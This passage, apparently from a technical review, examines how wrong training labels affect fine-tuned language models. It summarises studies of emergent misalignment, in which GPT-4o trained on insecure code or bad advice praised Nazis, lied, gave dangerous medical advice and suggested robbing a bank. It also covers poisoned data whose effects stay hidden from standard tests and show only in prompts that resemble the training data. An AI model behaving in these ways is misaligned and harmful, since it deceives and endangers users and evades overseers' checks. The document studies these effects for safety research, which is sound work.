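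The figures for correct labels also conflict with the paper's main table, in which a model fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews scores 40.0% on Flipkart, 69.1% on IMDB and 13.0% on GSM8K. If the model trained on wrong labels had matched those scores, the finding would have been interesting. The experiment shows only that the models trained on correct and wrong labels both failed to transfer and had similar scores.

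### Wrong answers and behaviour outside the task

A score on the task cannot measure changes in the model's other behaviour. Noisy labels can alter a model's confidence and its internal layers without changing its answers. Under some conditions, training on wrong answers also changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

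*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect and also found it after training on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. The paper counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

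Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Artificially raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. They propose that pre-training teaches a model many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This lowers the training loss but also strengthens the characters' other behaviour.

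Unlike this data, ordinary labelling errors are a minority of the examples, and most of them do not look like the work of a malicious person. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning datasets from this literature, of which 41 reportedly cause the effect. Researchers built most of the datasets to study the effect, so we can't infer from this ratio how often typical training data causes it.

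Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong or, in the code sets, once 75% of the code was insecure. Activation of the feature for dubious characters had already risen with 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

### How much wrong data GPT-4o tolerated

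Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, measured task performance and behaviour outside the task in the same experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four subjects, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. A language model graded answers to 100 new questions in each subject, and the researchers used unrelated questions to test for harmful behaviour. The table shows the results for obviously wrong training answers, with grades given as counts out of 96 to 100 answers.

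| Share of training answers that were wrong | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, poor or dangerous | 49 | 29 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Finance, poor or dangerous | 84 | 57 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health, poor or dangerous | 75 | 55 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law, poor or dangerous | 90 | 41 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance, excellent | 2 | 6 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 89 |
| Law, excellent | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 78 |
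| Finance, harmful on unrelated questions | 22.5% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Law, harmful on unrelated questions | 29.7% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper contradicts itself about these results. The abstract states that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the subject, and the conclusion states that safety suffers too. The results section describes the effect of the same amounts on both as insignificant. The counts of bad answers support the results section, because at 10% and 25% they are about the same as for the untuned model, which gave acceptable answers to between 96% and 100% of the questions.

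In finance, the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 when 10% of the training data was wrong. It was 17 when 50% was wrong, so the wrong answers probably did not cause the drop. Fine-tuning itself may have taught the model a plainer style that the grader scored lower. The experiment cannot settle this because Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on 6,000 entirely correct answers, which is the baseline a noise test needs. The point their graphs label as 100% correct is the untuned model.

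Ouyang and colleagues found harmful behaviour on unrelated questions only when at least 75% of the training answers were wrong. For code it never appeared, even at 90%, whereas Wang and colleagues saw it with 75% insecure code. One possible reason for the difference is that Ouyang and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0, where a harmful answer that would come up one time in ten at a higher temperature would usually not appear. The health figures are unusable because that table repeats the finance results line by line.

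### Model size and training length

Larger models resist wrong labels better in some ways but not in others. Burns and colleagues found that their strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). A developer who tested a small model could therefore overestimate how much wrong labels would harm a larger model's performance on the task and underestimate the harm outside it.

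The size threshold is not firm. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The training data and graders probably explain some of the difference.

Training length matters here, as it does for memorisation. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Early stopping only works if the developer checks behaviour outside the task during training, because the task score doesn't show when misalignment begins.

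### Adding clean data

Diluting bad training data with good data can make misbehaviour depend on the context, so that a standard test misses it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90% insecure code.

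Later training on clean data has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from a model by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues still found misbehaviour in code-like contexts after training on 10,000 helpful chat examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from superficial features of the clean data.

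Dilution also works unevenly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice lowered misalignment slightly at best. The subject of the bad advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

Clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some sets of bad examples had little or no effect when a model was trained on them alone. When the researchers added clean examples of a similar kind, the model picked up the unwanted behaviour, but mainly in contexts that shared a distinctive feature with the bad examples. Their explanation is that this feature always occurs with the task in the bad examples, so the model cannot tell which of the two the behaviour belongs to, and that clean examples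 of the same task without the feature let the model link the behaviour to the feature.

The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and the effect vanished when the bad examples had no distinguishing feature. Randomly flipped labels have no such feature, so the finding does not invalidate noise curves measured with random flips. Real errors more often have one, for example when they all come from one annotator's batch or one software template. If a developer tests a suspect batch on its own and finds no harm, the batch may still do harm in the full training set.

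### Claims that a noise test supports

A noise test supports claims that name the model, the training set, the kind and level of noise, the source of the test texts and the number of runs. Khan and Misri's results and those of Dubiński and colleagues support these:

- **A measured loss.** "Fine-tuned on 2,818 rows with 20% uniform noise, Laya scored 3.4 points lower than with clean labels on 1,065 new items from the same generator, in one run."
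- **A limit on the loss.** "With 10% uniform noise in the same set-up, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy was −1.7 to +1.4 points." The claim does not extend to real errors, which could cost more at the same rate.
- **A comparison within one set-up.** "At 20% noise, confusable-pair flips cost this model more accuracy than uniform flips did, 7.4 points against 3.4, in one run of each."
- **A counterexample.** "Low misalignment on standard questions does not guarantee low misalignment when the prompt resembles the training data." One well-run experiment is enough to refute a general claim of safety, whereas no single experiment can establish one.
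- **An absence of harm on particular questions.** "In 100 answers to this question at a temperature of 1, the model gave no harmful answer." The true rate for that question could still be about 3%, and a differently worded question needs its own test.
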